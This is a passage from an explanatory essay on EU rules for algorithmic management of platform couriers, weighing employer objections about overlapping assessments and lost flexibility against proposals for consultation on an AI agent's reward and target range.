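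The Commission had hoped to adopt its proposal in early December 2026. EFBWW, the European federation of building and wood workers' unions, reported that 800 people rallied in Brussels on 1 December, before the proposal's publication. No report of its adoption had appeared by 5 December. After adoption, the European Parliament and national governments would have to agree on the text. The Platform Work Directive took five years to go from the Commission's proposal to the deadline for national laws.

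Employers can object that they already face too many overlapping rules. For a single courier agent, a platform may need a data protection assessment, a health and safety assessment and an evaluation every two years, and from December 2027 it may also have to meet the AI Act's requirements. Small firms have fewer staff to do this work, and under the directive, governments should avoid placing unnecessary burdens on them. A law covering all workplaces would affect many such firms. A European survey that Aloisi and De Stefano cite found that 42% of small and medium-sized companies already use AI or algorithmic management.

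Employers can also reasonably argue for flexibility. If every change to the agent required consultation, the agent could not quickly lower targets during a heatwave. The directive acknowledges that platform work lets people choose their hours and earn extra income. Platforms might offer less of this freedom if they had to treat couriers as employees.

A law could address much of the objection about cost by letting employers use one trial and one set of records for all the assessments. It could also preserve flexibility by requiring consultation on the agent's reward and the range of targets it may set, while letting the agent make daily changes within that range. Neither change would require weaker limits on the targets themselves, which few existing rules restrict.
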